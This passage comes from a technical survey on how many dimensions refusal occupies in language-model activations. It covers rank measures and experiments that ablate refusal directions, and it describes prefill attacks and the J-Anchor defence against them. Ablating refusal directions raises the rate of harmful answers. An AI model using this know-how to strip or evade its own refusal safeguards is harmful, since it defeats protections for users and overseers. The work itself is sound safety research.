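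For example, suppose two coordinates of the activation average (1, 1) on harmful prompts and (−1, −1) on harmless ones. The first coordinate is much less noisy, so training puts almost all of every probe's weight on it. All 55 probes then point close to (1, 0), and their stack has a count of 1. If we delete the first coordinate and retrain, the second still separates the two kinds of prompt, and the new probes all point close to (0, 1). Both stacks have a count of 1, even though a classifier can detect harm along either of two perpendicular directions.

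In Llama, the second probes also lay near a single line of their own, though they agreed with each other less closely than the first probes did. Each probe is one direction by construction, and training stops once it finds a direction that works, even if others would work nearly as well.

Accurate second probes show that information about harm extends beyond the first probe's direction, but they do not prove that the model has two separate representations of harm. The first probe's direction may simply have been a poor match for the true difference between the two kinds of prompt. In the invented case, the difference in means is (2, 2), a single direction at 45 degrees to both sets of probes, so deleting the first probe's direction removes only half of the squared length of the difference in means. If Shah and colleagues had deleted the difference in means instead, both kinds of prompt would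 have had the same average, and a linear probe would have had almost nothing left to use.

Shah and colleagues also deleted either all 55 directions or just the first component of the stack while the model answered 100 harmful requests. The share of safe responses rose from 89% to 91% in both cases, which they interpret as evidence that one direction is enough. But a change of two responses in 100 is too small to distinguish the two interventions. Steering activations away from the harmful end of the first component had a clearer effect, raising the share of safe responses to 100% at the best setting while slightly reducing the model's accuracy on general knowledge questions. So the first component does influence the responses, though other directions may too.

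### Harmful refusals and over-refusals

Maskey and colleagues compared 48 over-refusals with 75 harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B correctly refused. Explaining 80% of the variance took more components for the over-refusals than for the harmful refusals, and the first component explained a smaller share of it.

The over-refusals have the higher count even though their sample is smaller. After centring, their 48 prompts have at most 47 components, while the 75 harmful refusals have at most 74. (The harmful refusals in the study's breakdown by task add up to 104 instead of 75, but both numbers are well above 48.) A wider mix of tasks can't explain the gap either, because all 48 over-refusals come from translation and sentiment analysis, whereas the harmful refusals come from all five tasks. More varied text within those two tasks could still explain it.

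The ceilings also mean that the order has to reverse at some higher threshold. The over-refusals need at most 47 components to explain all of their variance, while the harmful refusals would normally need 74. The result at 80% shows that the variance of harmful refusals is more concentrated in the top components, not that over-refusal has more dimensions at every threshold.

Maskey and colleagues also analysed a different matrix, built from a larger dataset of 3,725 prompts and twelve tasks. For each task, they computed one refusal direction for harmful refusals and another for over-refusals. They then measured how much of each set of directions the best single direction captures.

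| Model | Harmful refusals | Over-refusals | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 46.9% | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9% | 74.6% | 4.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5% | 67.3% | 6.2 |

In Llama, refusal directions are similar across tasks for harmful requests but not for over-refusals. This difference is small in the other two models. Maskey and colleagues therefore describe the result for harmful refusals as nearly the same across models, and the contrast with over-refusals as established only in Llama. The average directions for the two types of refusal were most similar in Gemma, with a cosine of 0.90 compared with 0.67 in Llama.

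Converting these shares into component counts would make the comparison worse, because small changes in the threshold change which refusals count as one-dimensional. At a threshold of 80%, all six sets of directions need at least two components, including the one at 79.7%. At 75%, one component is enough for harmful refusals in Llama and Qwen but not in Gemma. At 70%, one is enough for harmful refusals in all three models and for over-refusals in Qwen. The shares show that five of the six sets are fairly similar and one is not.

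Some of the low share in Llama may also come from estimation error. Keyword identification accounted for 155 of Llama's 233 over-refusals, while sentiment analysis accounted for 13 and message drafting for 12. Directions computed from so few prompts are noisy, which makes them look less alike than they are.

### Raw activations

The counts are much higher for ordinary activations, without subtracting harmless prompts or averaging into directions. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts, then ran the prompts through Qwen3 4B. They averaged the final-layer activations over all the tokens of each prompt and applied PCA to these averages. The first 42 components explained 64% of the variance, and it took 119 to reach 95%.

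Centred PCA on 150 prompts can return at most 149 components, so 119 is 80% of the maximum. Even a completely flat spectrum, with 149 equal eigenvalues, would reach the 95% threshold at 142 components. The first 42 components of the real spectrum hold 64% of the variance, while a flat spectrum would need 96 to reach that share. But the real spectrum has a long tail, and reaching 95% takes another 77 components that hold about 0.4% of the variance each. A larger set of prompts would raise the maximum and probably the count, so 119 is weak evidence of how many dimensions the activations have in general.

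The choice of prompts raises the count further. Li and colleagues used an algorithm to select prompts that cover many kinds of harm and many human values, with a concentration of borderline cases and at most two prompts derived from the same original. Prompts in such a set differ far more in topic than in anything a model would use to decide whether to refuse.

Li and colleagues used the components to test how well activations could predict the human ratings, and did not intend their number as a measure of refusal. For comparison, they used 42 readable features such as "child harm" or "criminal activities", which explained 27.3% of the variation in ratings. The first 42 components explained 33.9%. Selecting from all 119 components gave a model with 70 predictors that explained 39.1%. The extra components raised the share of activation variance from 64% to 95% but improved the prediction by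 only about five percentage points. Some of that improvement may be overfitting, since the model had 70 predictors for 150 prompts. Most of the variance in the later components seems to have little to do with perceived harm.

Shah and colleagues report 1 component at the same threshold, which does not conflict with this count of 119 because the rows of their matrix are trained classifiers rather than whole prompts.

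### Fixing a rank in practice

A method that edits activations or weights must choose how many refusal directions to use. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) sets this number with an explained-variance threshold of 90%. It defends against prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening of the model's answer so that the model continues it instead of refusing. Yang, Zhao and Li found that as the model processes such an opening, its refusal signal fades to the level of harmless prompts, while its harmfulness signal stays detectable. J-Anchor records both signals before the forced opening begins and restores the refusal signal when it drops.

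Yang and colleagues build the matrix behind the refusal signal from a list of refusal words rather than from prompts. The list includes "sorry", "cannot", "unable" and "decline", along with Chinese equivalents and variants in spacing and capitalisation. Each word has an output vector, which the model uses to score that word as the next token. From these vectors they subtract the mean output vector of the whole vocabulary, rather than the mean of the refusal words, so whatever the refusal words have in common stays in the matrix. They then translate the results into directions at earlier layers with the Jacobian lens, an average of how small changes at one layer affect the last layer.

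The count for each layer is the smallest number of components that together account for at least 90% of the sum of squared singular values. It depends on how much the words on the list differ from one another and on how the list was put together. Suppose two refusal words have perpendicular directions of equal length. With one entry per word, each component accounts for 50% of the total, and the count is 2. If the list instead has nine variants of the first word, all with the same direction and length, and one entry for the second, the first component accounts for 90% and the count falls to 1, even though the model is the same.

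For harmfulness, Yang and colleagues keep one component instead of applying the threshold, and they use it only to measure the signal. Every retained refusal component can also receive a correction. The refusal components share a minimum target, in units of each component's normal variation on harmless text, so the last component needed to reach 90% can receive as large a correction, in those units, as the first. The variance a refusal component explains therefore affects only whether the defence can act on it.

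The defence cut the success rate of attacks with a short fixed opening from between 54% and 89% to at most 3.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5 4B. The extra components may not be necessary, though. Yang and colleagues also tried a version with a single refusal direction per layer, computed from the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts. On one benchmark, across four models, attacks with the short opening succeeded 0% to 4.8% of the time against this version and 0% to 3.8% against the full method. The gap was wider with forced openings of 500 tokens, at 1.6% to 17.9% for the single-direction version and 0% to 11.5% for the full method. The comparison does not isolate the effect of rank, because the two versions also find their directions and set their strength differently.

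*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* presets its refusal subspace to four dimensions instead of using a variance threshold. The subspace consists of the mean refusal direction and three directions of variation around it. The direction that triggers a backdoor overlaps with refusal, so deleting the backdoor from the weights also damages refusal unless the edit leaves this subspace alone.

To judge how many directions to protect, the study measured the cosine between the backdoor direction and refusal subspaces of increasing rank. For a backdoor that makes the model insult the user, the average cosine with the mean refusal direction alone was 0.11 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.29 in Qwen3 4B. With four directions, it rose to 0.40 and 0.59. In Qwen, the four-dimensional subspace contains about 35% of the backdoor direction's squared length, compared with 8% for the mean direction. The cosine cannot fall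 as directions are added to the subspace, so what matters is how fast it rises. The fifth through tenth directions added between 0.03 and 0.11 in total.

The choice also affected safety. In Gemma, removing one such backdoor without protecting refusal raised the rate of harmful responses by 14.0 percentage points. Protecting the mean direction reduced the increase to 11.6 points, and protecting all four directions reduced it to 5.8.

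A separate experiment tested whether the three extra directions affect refusal directly. Gemma refused 95.3% of 128 harmful requests before ablation. Ablating the mean direction in one middle layer lowered this to 48.4%, ablating only the other three lowered it to 26.6%, and ablating all four lowered it to 18.0%. In Qwen, the same ablations lowered the rate from 96.1% to 69.5%, 59.4% and 43.8%, respectively. In both models, the three directions of variation around the mean together reduced refusals more than the mean direction did.

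Part of this comes from the size of the change. As a control, the study removed equally large components along random directions. In Gemma, refusal rates were 73% to 92% after random removals matched in size to the mean direction, and 64% to 74% after those matched to the three extra directions. Removing the extra directions still had a much larger effect than their controls, so a rank-one refusal subspace would have missed directions that affect the model's behaviour. The evidence for stopping at rank four is weaker, because the study compared higher ranks only by their overlap with the backdoor and did not test whether a fifth direction also affects refusal.

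## Participation ratio, entropy rank and stable rank

The participation ratio, the entropy rank and the stable rank each summarize a spectrum as a single number, which can be fractional. Unlike an explained-variance count, they don't require choosing a threshold. All three equal k when a spectrum has k equal eigenvalues and the rest are zero, but on less even spectra they can differ by a factor of ten or more. Researchers have rarely applied them to refusal, and the main exception is Labunets's work on stable rank.

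### One family of counts

All three measures start from each component's share of the total variance. If the eigenvalues are λ₁, λ₂, …, λₙ, the share of component i is

pᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + … + λₙ)

The shares add up to 1, like probabilities, and the counts are

stable rank = 1 / (largest pᵢ)

participation ratio = 1 / (p₁² + … + pₙ²)

entropy rank = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − … − pₙ ln pₙ)

Each count is the reciprocal of a typical share. Imagine the total variance as many small, equal units, and pick one at random. It belongs to component i with probability pᵢ, so the average share of the component it belongs to is p₁ × p₁ + p₂ × p₂ + …, and one over that average is the participation ratio. The entropy rank comes from the geometric mean of the same shares, and the stable rank from their maximum. The harmonic mean gives the ordinary rank, which is the number of eigenvalues above zero. The harmonic mean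 of positive numbers never exceeds the geometric mean, which never exceeds the ordinary mean, which never exceeds the maximum. Taking reciprocals reverses the order:

stable rank ≤ participation ratio ≤ entropy rank ≤ rank

The four are equal only if all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal.

Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists, derives the three soft counts from the Rényi entropies, a family of measures of how evenly a distribution spreads:

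H(q) = ln(p₁^q + … + pₙ^q) / (1 − q)

A higher q gives more weight to the large eigenvalues. The exponential of H(q) is the rank at q = 0, the entropy rank in the limit as q approaches 1, the participation ratio at q = 2, and the stable rank as q goes to infinity.

The participation ratio is also at most the square of the stable rank, because the sum of the squared shares is at least the square of the largest share. The stable rank sets no such limit on the entropy rank, which can be large even when the stable rank is close to 1.

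Several fields arrived at these formulas separately. Ecologists have long used the exponential of an entropy as an "effective number of species", computed from the share of each species rather than each component. According to *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), a study of how transformers represent concepts, the participation ratio has roots in physics and in neuroscience, where it measures the dimensionality of a neural population's activity. The stable rank is a standard tool in the analysis of randomised matrix algorithms. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024) explain in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* that a tiny change to a matrix can alter its ordinary rank but barely changes its stable rank. This matters for activations because a matrix built from 60 prompts, each with thousands of coordinates, will almost always have rank 60.

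### One spectrum through every measure

Suppose a matrix has one eigenvalue of 60 and forty eigenvalues of 1. The total is 100, so the first component has a share of 0.6 and each of the others has 0.01. A refusal matrix could look like this if one direction were strong and the prompts also varied slightly in forty other ways.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 100 / 60 | 1.7 | How many directions as strong as the strongest would add up to the total variance? |
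| Participation ratio | 100² / (60² + 40 × 1²) | 2.7 | How many equal directions would give two random units of variance the same chance of sharing a component? |
| Entropy rank | exp(0.306 + 1.842) | 8.6 | How many equal directions would leave the same uncertainty about which component a random unit belongs to? |
| Count at 80% | 60 + 20 × 1 | 21 | How many components retain 80% of the variance? |
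| Count at 90% | 60 + 30 × 1 | 31 | How many retain 90%? |
| Count at 95% | 60 + 35 × 1 | 36 | How many retain 95%? |
| Rank | 1 + 40 | 41 | How many directions have any variance at all? |

The results range from 1.7 to 41, and all of them are correct, but they don't identify which directions to keep. The top three components here hold only 62% of the variance, so a participation ratio of 2.7 doesn't mean that the data lie close to a three-dimensional subspace. Del Giudice gives a similar warning about an ellipsoid that has two effective dimensions but is not close to a flat disc.

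Most of the disagreement comes from the small eigenvalues. The next table keeps the first eigenvalue at 60 and divides the remaining 40 units of variance in three ways.

| Spectrum | Stable rank | Participation ratio | Entropy rank | Count at 95% | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and two of 20 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3 | 3 |
| 60 and forty of 1 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 8.6 | 36 | 41 |
| 60 and four hundred of 0.1 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 22 | 351 | 401 |

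The stable rank stays the same because it depends only on the largest share. The participation ratio rises slightly but can't go above 2.8, the square of the stable rank. The entropy rank keeps growing, by a factor of about 2.5 each time the tail splits into ten times as many pieces. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses both measures to study how similar language models' answers are, and also notes that the measures can differ when the tail is heavy.

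Del Giudice recommends the entropy rank for general use and the participation ratio as a more conservative estimate, and advises against the stable rank because it misses so much of the spectrum. The stable rank is still useful for refusal, because its reciprocal is the largest share of the total variance that deleting a single direction can remove, which is 60% here. That share is close to what a researcher wants to know before ablating one direction, as long as the variance in the matrix comes from refusal.

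In raw activations, a low effective rank often has a cause unrelated to refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that a single coordinate holds 59% of the activation variance in Qwen2.5-7B. That alone limits the stable rank of those activations to at most 1.7 and the participation ratio to at most 2.9, however the model handles refusal.

### Squared and unsquared values

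*The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) defines effective rank as the exponential of the entropy of a matrix's singular values, without squaring them. The result therefore depends on whether it is computed from the covariance matrix or the data matrix. A covariance matrix's singular values are its eigenvalues, so the worked spectrum still gives 8.6. The data matrix's singular values are proportional to the square roots of those eigenvalues, here 7.7 and forty values of 1. The largest value's share of the total falls from 60% to 16%, and the effective rank rises to 34. Taking square roots narrows the gap between large and small values, so the effective rank of the data matrix is never smaller than the entropy rank.

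Roy and Vetterli also use a 1960 result by the information theorist Campbell to interpret their measure. If R independent random vectors each have a covariance matrix with the worked spectrum, there are 41^R possible products of one coordinate from each vector. A full description of these products takes 41^R coefficients, but as R grows, about 8.6^R are enough to make the relative error vanish. On average, then, about 8.6 coefficients per vector matter. The count at 95% is much higher, at 36, because it applies to each vector separately and must cover all the weak directions that a vector might use.

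The participation ratio has the same ambiguity. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, compute it from covariance eigenvalues for activations but from unsquared singular values for a regression matrix. Using unsquared singular values in the worked example gives 22.8 instead of 2.7.

The opposite mistake can occur with the stable rank. Its usual definition squares the singular values of a matrix, which is right for a data matrix. Applied to a covariance matrix, it squares the eigenvalues, and the result for the worked spectrum drops from 1.7 to 1.01. Ipsen and Saibaba therefore use a separate formula for covariance matrices, the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest. They call this the "intrinsic dimension", but it is unrelated to the nearest-neighbour estimates of the same name.

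They also note that some authors call the stable rank the "effective rank". *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* uses that name for the number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance. The effective rank of the worked example could therefore be 1.7, 8.6, 34 or 36, depending on the definition and the matrix.

### Stable rank and the first word of a refusal

Labunets found stable ranks of about 1 to 3 in OLMo 2 1B for all seven sets of 60 prompts from public safety benchmarks, in both a middle layer and the last layer.

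Labunets traces this concentration to supervised training on refusals that open with the same token. For the last-layer activation, the gradient of the training loss on that token is

g = Wp − w

Here w is the output vector of the target token, and Wp is the average of all output vectors, weighted by the model's current token probabilities. Training lowers the loss by moving against the gradient, towards w, which is the same for all refusals with the same first token.

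A lemma makes this precise for the training targets. Build a matrix with one row per refusal and one column per token in the vocabulary, and put a 1 in each row under the refusal's first token and 0 everywhere else. No row has a 1 in two columns, so the products between different columns are all zero, and the eigenvalues are simply the number of times each token occurs. Therefore

stable rank of the targets = 1 / (frequency of the commonest first token)

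Suppose that 45 of 60 refusals begin with "I", 10 with "Sorry" and 5 with "As". The spectrum is the tally of openings, so the soft counts work exactly as they do for an ecologist counting species. The stable rank is 60/45 = 1.33, the participation ratio is 1.7 and the entropy rank is 2.1. If the other 15 refusals all had different openings, the entropy rank would rise to 3.5, but the stable rank would still be 1.33. According to the lemma, adding rare openings changes the stable rank only if it makes the most common opening less frequent.

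The lemma covers the targets, which are several steps removed from the activations. The gradient also depends on the model's existing predictions, is transformed by the output vectors, and then passes back through the layers. Labunets proves that multiplying by an invertible matrix changes the stable rank by at most a factor of κ², where κ is the ratio of the most to the least that the matrix can stretch a vector. This bound is useful only when κ is small. If κ = 10, the factor is 100, which rules out nothing for a matrix with 80 rows, because its stable rank is already between 1 and 80. Ipsen and Saibaba show that such a multiplication can push the stable rank to its maximum or minimum.

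Labunets directly measured how the variety of refusal openings affects the stable rank of the gradients. Labunets took 80 harmful prompts that the model itself refuses with an answer starting with "I", paired them with short refusals drawn from pools of 1 to 16 different openings, and computed the gradients without training the model. More openings gave a higher stable rank at every layer from the middle of the model to the end. The middle-layer value was 1.9 to 2.5 times the last-layer value in all nine settings. The ratio between the targets and the middle layer varied more, from 0.5 to 1.9.

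A single linear map for all the prompts reproduced part of the relation between the two layers. The gradients it predicted had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the real ones, but the error was 59% of the size of the real gradient matrix. Labunets fitted and tested the map on the same 80 prompts, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

Another test compared the activation changes caused by training steps with the refusal activations. For each prompt, Labunets took one tiny gradient step towards a given answer, recorded how the activation moved, and then restored the model. In the middle layer, steps towards a refusal moved activations along the refusal direction on average, while steps towards a compliant answer or random English words moved them the opposite way. The stable ranks of these movements were close to those of the refusal activations.

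The evidence is weaker for the rest of the refusal subspace, which describes variation around the mean. In the last layer, this part overlapped more with movements towards refusals than with those towards other answers. In the middle layer, the overlap was lower and depended more on the set of prompts than on the type of answer. Training on refusals seems to explain the average refusal direction in the middle layer better than the directions around it.

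### Varied openings and the effect of ablation

If a high stable rank means that refusal relies less on one direction, ablating that direction should have less effect. Labunets tested this in two ways.

The first experiment left the model unchanged and varied the prompts. Labunets chose nine subsets of 80 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public training dataset that pairs each prompt with a response. The model refused prompts at the same rate in every subset, but the number of different first tokens in the dataset's responses ranged from 1 to 16 across subsets. Subsets with more first tokens had a higher stable rank in the middle and late layers. With these subsets, ablating the difference in means also increased harmful answers less and reduced refusals slightly less.

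The openings can't have caused these differences directly, because the model was the same for every subset and the activations come from the prompts alone, before any reply. The differences must come from the prompts. Prompts whose written responses open in many ways may well be more varied in topic or style, which would spread out their activations regardless of refusal training. The model's own refusals were also much less varied than the responses in the collection.

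The second experiment is stronger because it changes the training data and keeps the prompts fixed. Labunets took 40 harmless chemistry questions that the model normally answers and paired them with five sets of refusals. The sets used 1, 4, 8, 12 and 16 different first tokens, each in an equal or nearly equal number of refusals. By the lemma, the stable ranks of the target sets should be about 1, 4, 8, 10 and 13. Labunets fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo on each set and stopped at the first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions.

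More varied openings were again associated with a higher stable rank and a smaller drop in refusals after ablation. The largest drop at any point in training was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16. On 40 questions, that is a difference of seven refusals, so the comparison between these two models alone is not strong evidence, but the trend across all five models is more convincing.

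This experiment supports the claim that varied openings make refusal harder to remove with one direction, at least in this model. It doesn't show that the higher stable rank is the reason, because a shorter refusal direction could still explain both results. The models also needed different numbers of training steps to reach the 60% mark, and the effect of ablation changed quickly during training.

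Labunets's comparison of released versions of OLMo 2 1B suggests that stable rank is at most part of the explanation. The version with only supervised training and the versions with further training had similar stable ranks and refusal directions of similar length, yet ablation removed substantially less refusal from the supervised version. Labunets also cautions that stable rank doesn't measure how strongly a direction controls refusal, and that a layer can have a high stable rank but little effect on behaviour.

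### Shared wording and harmful prompts

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, partly tested the role of refusal wording in a different model, Llama 2 7B. They found that harmful prompts paired with refusals produce concentrated gradients. To see whether the repeated wording of the refusals was responsible, they compared three groups of 200 examples: harmful prompts paired with refusals, harmless prompts paired with the same refusals in random order, and the same harmless prompts paired with helpful answers. They measured the share of the squared gradient length in the top ten directions, before and after subtracting each group's mean gradient.

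| Prompts and answers | Top ten directions, uncentred | Top ten directions, centred |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, refusals | 78% | 59% |
| Harmless prompts, refusals | 57% | 32% |
| Harmless prompts, helpful answers | 29% | 24% |

Replacing helpful answers with refusals raised the uncentred share from 29% to 57%, which fits Labunets's account. After centring, the same change added only 8 percentage points, so most of the effect of shared wording is in the mean gradient. Switching from harmless to harmful prompts then added 27 points.

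Chen and colleagues conclude that the concentration also depends on an interaction between harmful prompts and refusals. The experiment can't establish an interaction, because it has no group of harmful prompts with helpful answers. Harmful prompts from safety benchmarks may resemble one another more than harmless prompts do, and so produce similar gradients whatever the answer. Either way, the wording of refusals doesn't explain all of the concentration. However, Chen and colleagues compute gradients with respect to the model's parameters over whole responses, while Labunets's gradients are with respect to activations and cover only the first token.

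### What a stable rank of 1 to 3 leaves open

The low stable ranks in OLMo show that one direction accounts for a large part of the matrix, at least a third of the total squared length when the stable rank is 3 or less. They do not show how many other directions there are. Suppose a matrix with 60 rows has a stable rank of exactly 3. It could have three equal nonzero eigenvalues, and then the participation ratio, the entropy rank and the count at 95% would all be 3. Or it could have one eigenvalue with a third of the total and 59 equal ones sharing the rest. The participation ratio would then be 8.4, the entropy rank would be 29, and the count at 95% would be 56.

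The dominant direction is probably close to the mean, because Labunets didn't centre the matrix. The top component of the movements caused by training steps had an average cosine of 0.96 with their mean. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* reports similar dominance in uncentred text embeddings. Ipsen and Saibaba showed that adding the mean back to a centred spectrum raises the stable rank by at most one, but can lower it by any amount. An uncentred stable rank of 3 therefore implies a centred one of at least 2, with no upper limit except the number of prompts. In the earlier invented case with 100 equal axes, the uncentred value was 2.9 and the centred value was 100.

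A single unusual prompt can have a similar effect. Ipsen and Saibaba point out that deleting a row can raise the stable rank, though it never raises the ordinary rank. For example, a matrix with 60 mutually perpendicular rows, 59 of length 1 and one of length 10, has a stable rank of 159/100, or about 1.6. Deleting the long row raises it to 59. Nothing suggests that this happened in OLMo, where seven sets of prompts gave similar values. But a stable rank from a single small set could depend heavily on one row.

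Labunets also estimated each refusal direction from the same prompts used to test its ablation. This favours ablation and does not show how well the directions would work on new prompts. All the results come from one small family of models and English prompts.

### Soft counts for other refusal data

Labunets's stable ranks appear to be the only published values of any of these three measures for refusal activations. Quemy reports a participation ratio for Qwen2.5-7B, but it comes from ordinary text.

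We can still calculate soft counts from some published figures for stacks of directions, because the stable rank is one over the first component's share of the variance. In the stack of 55 harm probes from Llama 3.1 8B, the first component explained at least 95% of the variance in nearly every layer. In those layers, the stable rank is at most 1.05, the participation ratio at most 1.11 and the entropy rank at most 1.5, so the choice of measure makes little difference.

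It matters more for the task directions that Maskey and colleagues computed in the same model. The best single direction captured 79.7% of the harmful-refusal directions and 46.9% of the over-refusal directions, which gives stable ranks of 1.3 and 2.1. The participation ratio must lie between 1.3 and 1.6 for harmful refusals and between 2.1 and 4.5 for over-refusals. Both measures are therefore higher for over-refusal.

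The measures diverge further for directions that are only moderately similar. The earlier stack of eleven directions with pairwise cosines of 0.5 has a participation ratio of 3.1, a stable rank of 1.8, an entropy rank of 5.7 and a count of 10 at 95%.

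## Intrinsic-dimension estimates from nearest neighbours

All the measures so far count the straight axes that a set of activations occupies. A curve can occupy many axes even though one number is enough to locate any point on it. Nearest-neighbour estimators use the distances between nearby points to estimate how many numbers are needed, which is called the intrinsic dimension. No such estimate appears to have been published for refusal activations, and the closest work uses other data. The estimators also do not measure the gap between harmful and harmless prompts, which defines the refusal direction.

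### Curved sets and straight components

Points spread evenly along a half-circle of radius 1 can be described by one coordinate, the angle. Their variance is 0.5 along the diameter and about 0.095 perpendicular to it, so the first principal component explains 84% of the total variance, and reaching a 95% threshold requires two components.

A curve that bends through more dimensions can need any number of components. Take an angle t, spread evenly around a full circle, and give each point these 20 coordinates:

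cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 10t, sin 10t

Every coordinate has a variance of 0.5 and no two are correlated, so the spectrum has 20 equal eigenvalues. The stable rank, participation ratio and entropy rank are all 20, and 19 components are needed to explain 95% of the variance. The intrinsic dimension is one, because the single parameter t determines every coordinate.

Refusal could in principle have such a shape. If activations moved along an arc as requests became more harmful, the linear counts would give several dimensions for a single scale of harmfulness. An intrinsic dimension of one would still not be the same as the single direction that Arditi and colleagues found. A curve changes direction along its length, so adding one fixed vector would push some activations off it.

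### Two estimators

Doubling the radius multiplies a disc's area by 4, a ball's volume by 8, and a d-dimensional ball's volume by 2^d. If points fill the space evenly, the number of neighbours within that radius grows by the same factor, so in higher dimensions most of a point's neighbours sit near the outer edge of its neighbourhood. The estimators use the distances to these neighbours to estimate d.

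Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced TwoNN, which uses only two neighbours per point. Let T₁ be the distance to the nearest neighbour, T₂ the distance to the second nearest, and μ = T₂/T₁. Given T₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of that radius. For μ to exceed some number x, it must lie in a smaller ball with 1/x of the radius, which has a fraction (1/x)^d of the volume. Therefore

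share of points with μ greater than x = x^(−d)

The density of points cancels out. It can vary across the data, as long as it is roughly constant out to each point's second neighbour. Taking logarithms gives −ln(share) = d ln μ, so a plot of −ln(share) against ln μ should be a straight line through the origin with slope d. Suppose five points have these ratios:

| Ratio μ | ln μ | Share of points with a larger ratio | −ln(share) |
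|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| 1.3 | 0.26 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| 2.4 | 0.88 | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| 3.0 | 1.10 | 0 | infinite |

The best-fitting line through the origin for the first four points has a slope of 1.9, so the data are about two-dimensional. The fit leaves out the last point because its value is infinite. Facco and colleagues drop the 10% of points with the largest ratios anyway, since a few outliers can change the slope. In a heavy-tailed test set with 20 dimensions, dropping them moved the estimate from 6 to 22. Another version of TwoNN estimates the dimension without fitting a line, as one over the average of ln μ, which gives 1.8 for all five points.

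TwoNN works well on curved data in simple cases. It estimated a dimension of 2.01 for 2,500 points on a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space, while PCA would find variance along all three axes.

Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, gives a shortcut for estimating dimension from a single ratio μ of neighbour distances: d = ln 2 / ln μ. The formula is exact if μ is the median ratio. The median is 2 in one dimension, 1.41 in two, 1.07 in ten and 1.007 in a hundred, so a high estimate depends on very small differences between distances.

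The maximum-likelihood estimator, which Levina and Bickel proposed in 2004, uses k neighbours instead of two. With T₁ to Tₖ as the distances from a point x to its neighbours,

d(x) = (k − 1) / [ln(Tₖ/T₁) + ln(Tₖ/T₂) + … + ln(Tₖ/Tₖ₋₁)]

If five neighbours lie at distances 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the logarithms of the ratios of the largest distance to each distance add up to 3.26, and the estimate is 4/3.26 = 1.2. If they lie at 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, closer to the largest distance, the sum is 1.38 and the estimate is 2.9. Averaging the reciprocals of the estimates over all points and inverting the result gives a single estimate for the dataset. With k = 2, this is the version of TwoNN that doesn't fit a line.

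A third estimator, Gride, compares more distant neighbours, such as the fourth with the second. Denti, Doimo and colleagues developed it in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2021) to reduce the effect of noise and show how the estimate changes with distance.

These methods underestimate the dimension when it is high. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, drew samples of 5,000 points from balls of known dimension, and both TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator underestimated the dimension by more as it rose. In high dimensions even the nearest neighbour is far away, so the assumption of constant density fails. Studies of refusal often have far fewer points, from only a few hundred prompts.

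For a cloud with no curvature, a neighbour estimate may add little information beyond the spectrum. Hadfield considers a Gaussian cloud, where the squared distance between two points is a weighted sum of squared normal variables, with weights proportional to the eigenvalues. A standard approximation replaces this sum with one that has d equal weights, which follows a scaled chi-squared distribution. Matching the mean and variance gives a d equal to the participation ratio. The approximation is rough for nearest neighbours because their distances come from the extreme low end of the distribution.

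### The gap between harmful and harmless prompts

Suppose that harmful and harmless activations both vary along the same three axes, with a variance of 1 on each, and that their means lie 20 apart along a fourth axis, the refusal direction. With enough prompts, the two nearest neighbours of every harmful prompt are also harmful, and TwoNN gives about 3. The pooled variance along the fourth axis is 100, so the participation ratio is 103²/(100² + 3) = 1.06. The refusal direction dominates the participation ratio, while TwoNN counts only the other three axes. The TwoNN estimate would stay at about 3 if the two groups were ten times farther apart, or if they were moved together until the model no longer distinguished them.

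Subtracting harmless activations from harmful ones doesn't make neighbour estimates reflect the refusal direction r. Each paired difference is r plus some variation, and r cancels when we measure the distance between two differences. Centring the differences therefore doesn't change the estimates.

Pooling can also mix groups with different dimensions. If refused prompts varied in 5 ways and answered prompts in 20, with equal numbers of each, the averaging version of TwoNN would give 1/(0.5/5 + 0.5/20) = 8, which describes neither group. Researchers could avoid this by estimating each group's dimension separately. That would show how much refused prompts differ from one another, but researchers would still need another measure for what separates them from answered prompts.

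### Paired answers to safety questions

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) comes closest to a direct estimate. It applies TwoNN to activation differences from 38 multiple-choice datasets in six chat models. Seven of the datasets cover safety topics such as illegal activities and mental health. Each point represents one question in a dataset, and is the difference between the activations when the question is followed by a safe answer and when it is followed by an unsafe one. The model is therefore reading an answer rather than refusing a request.

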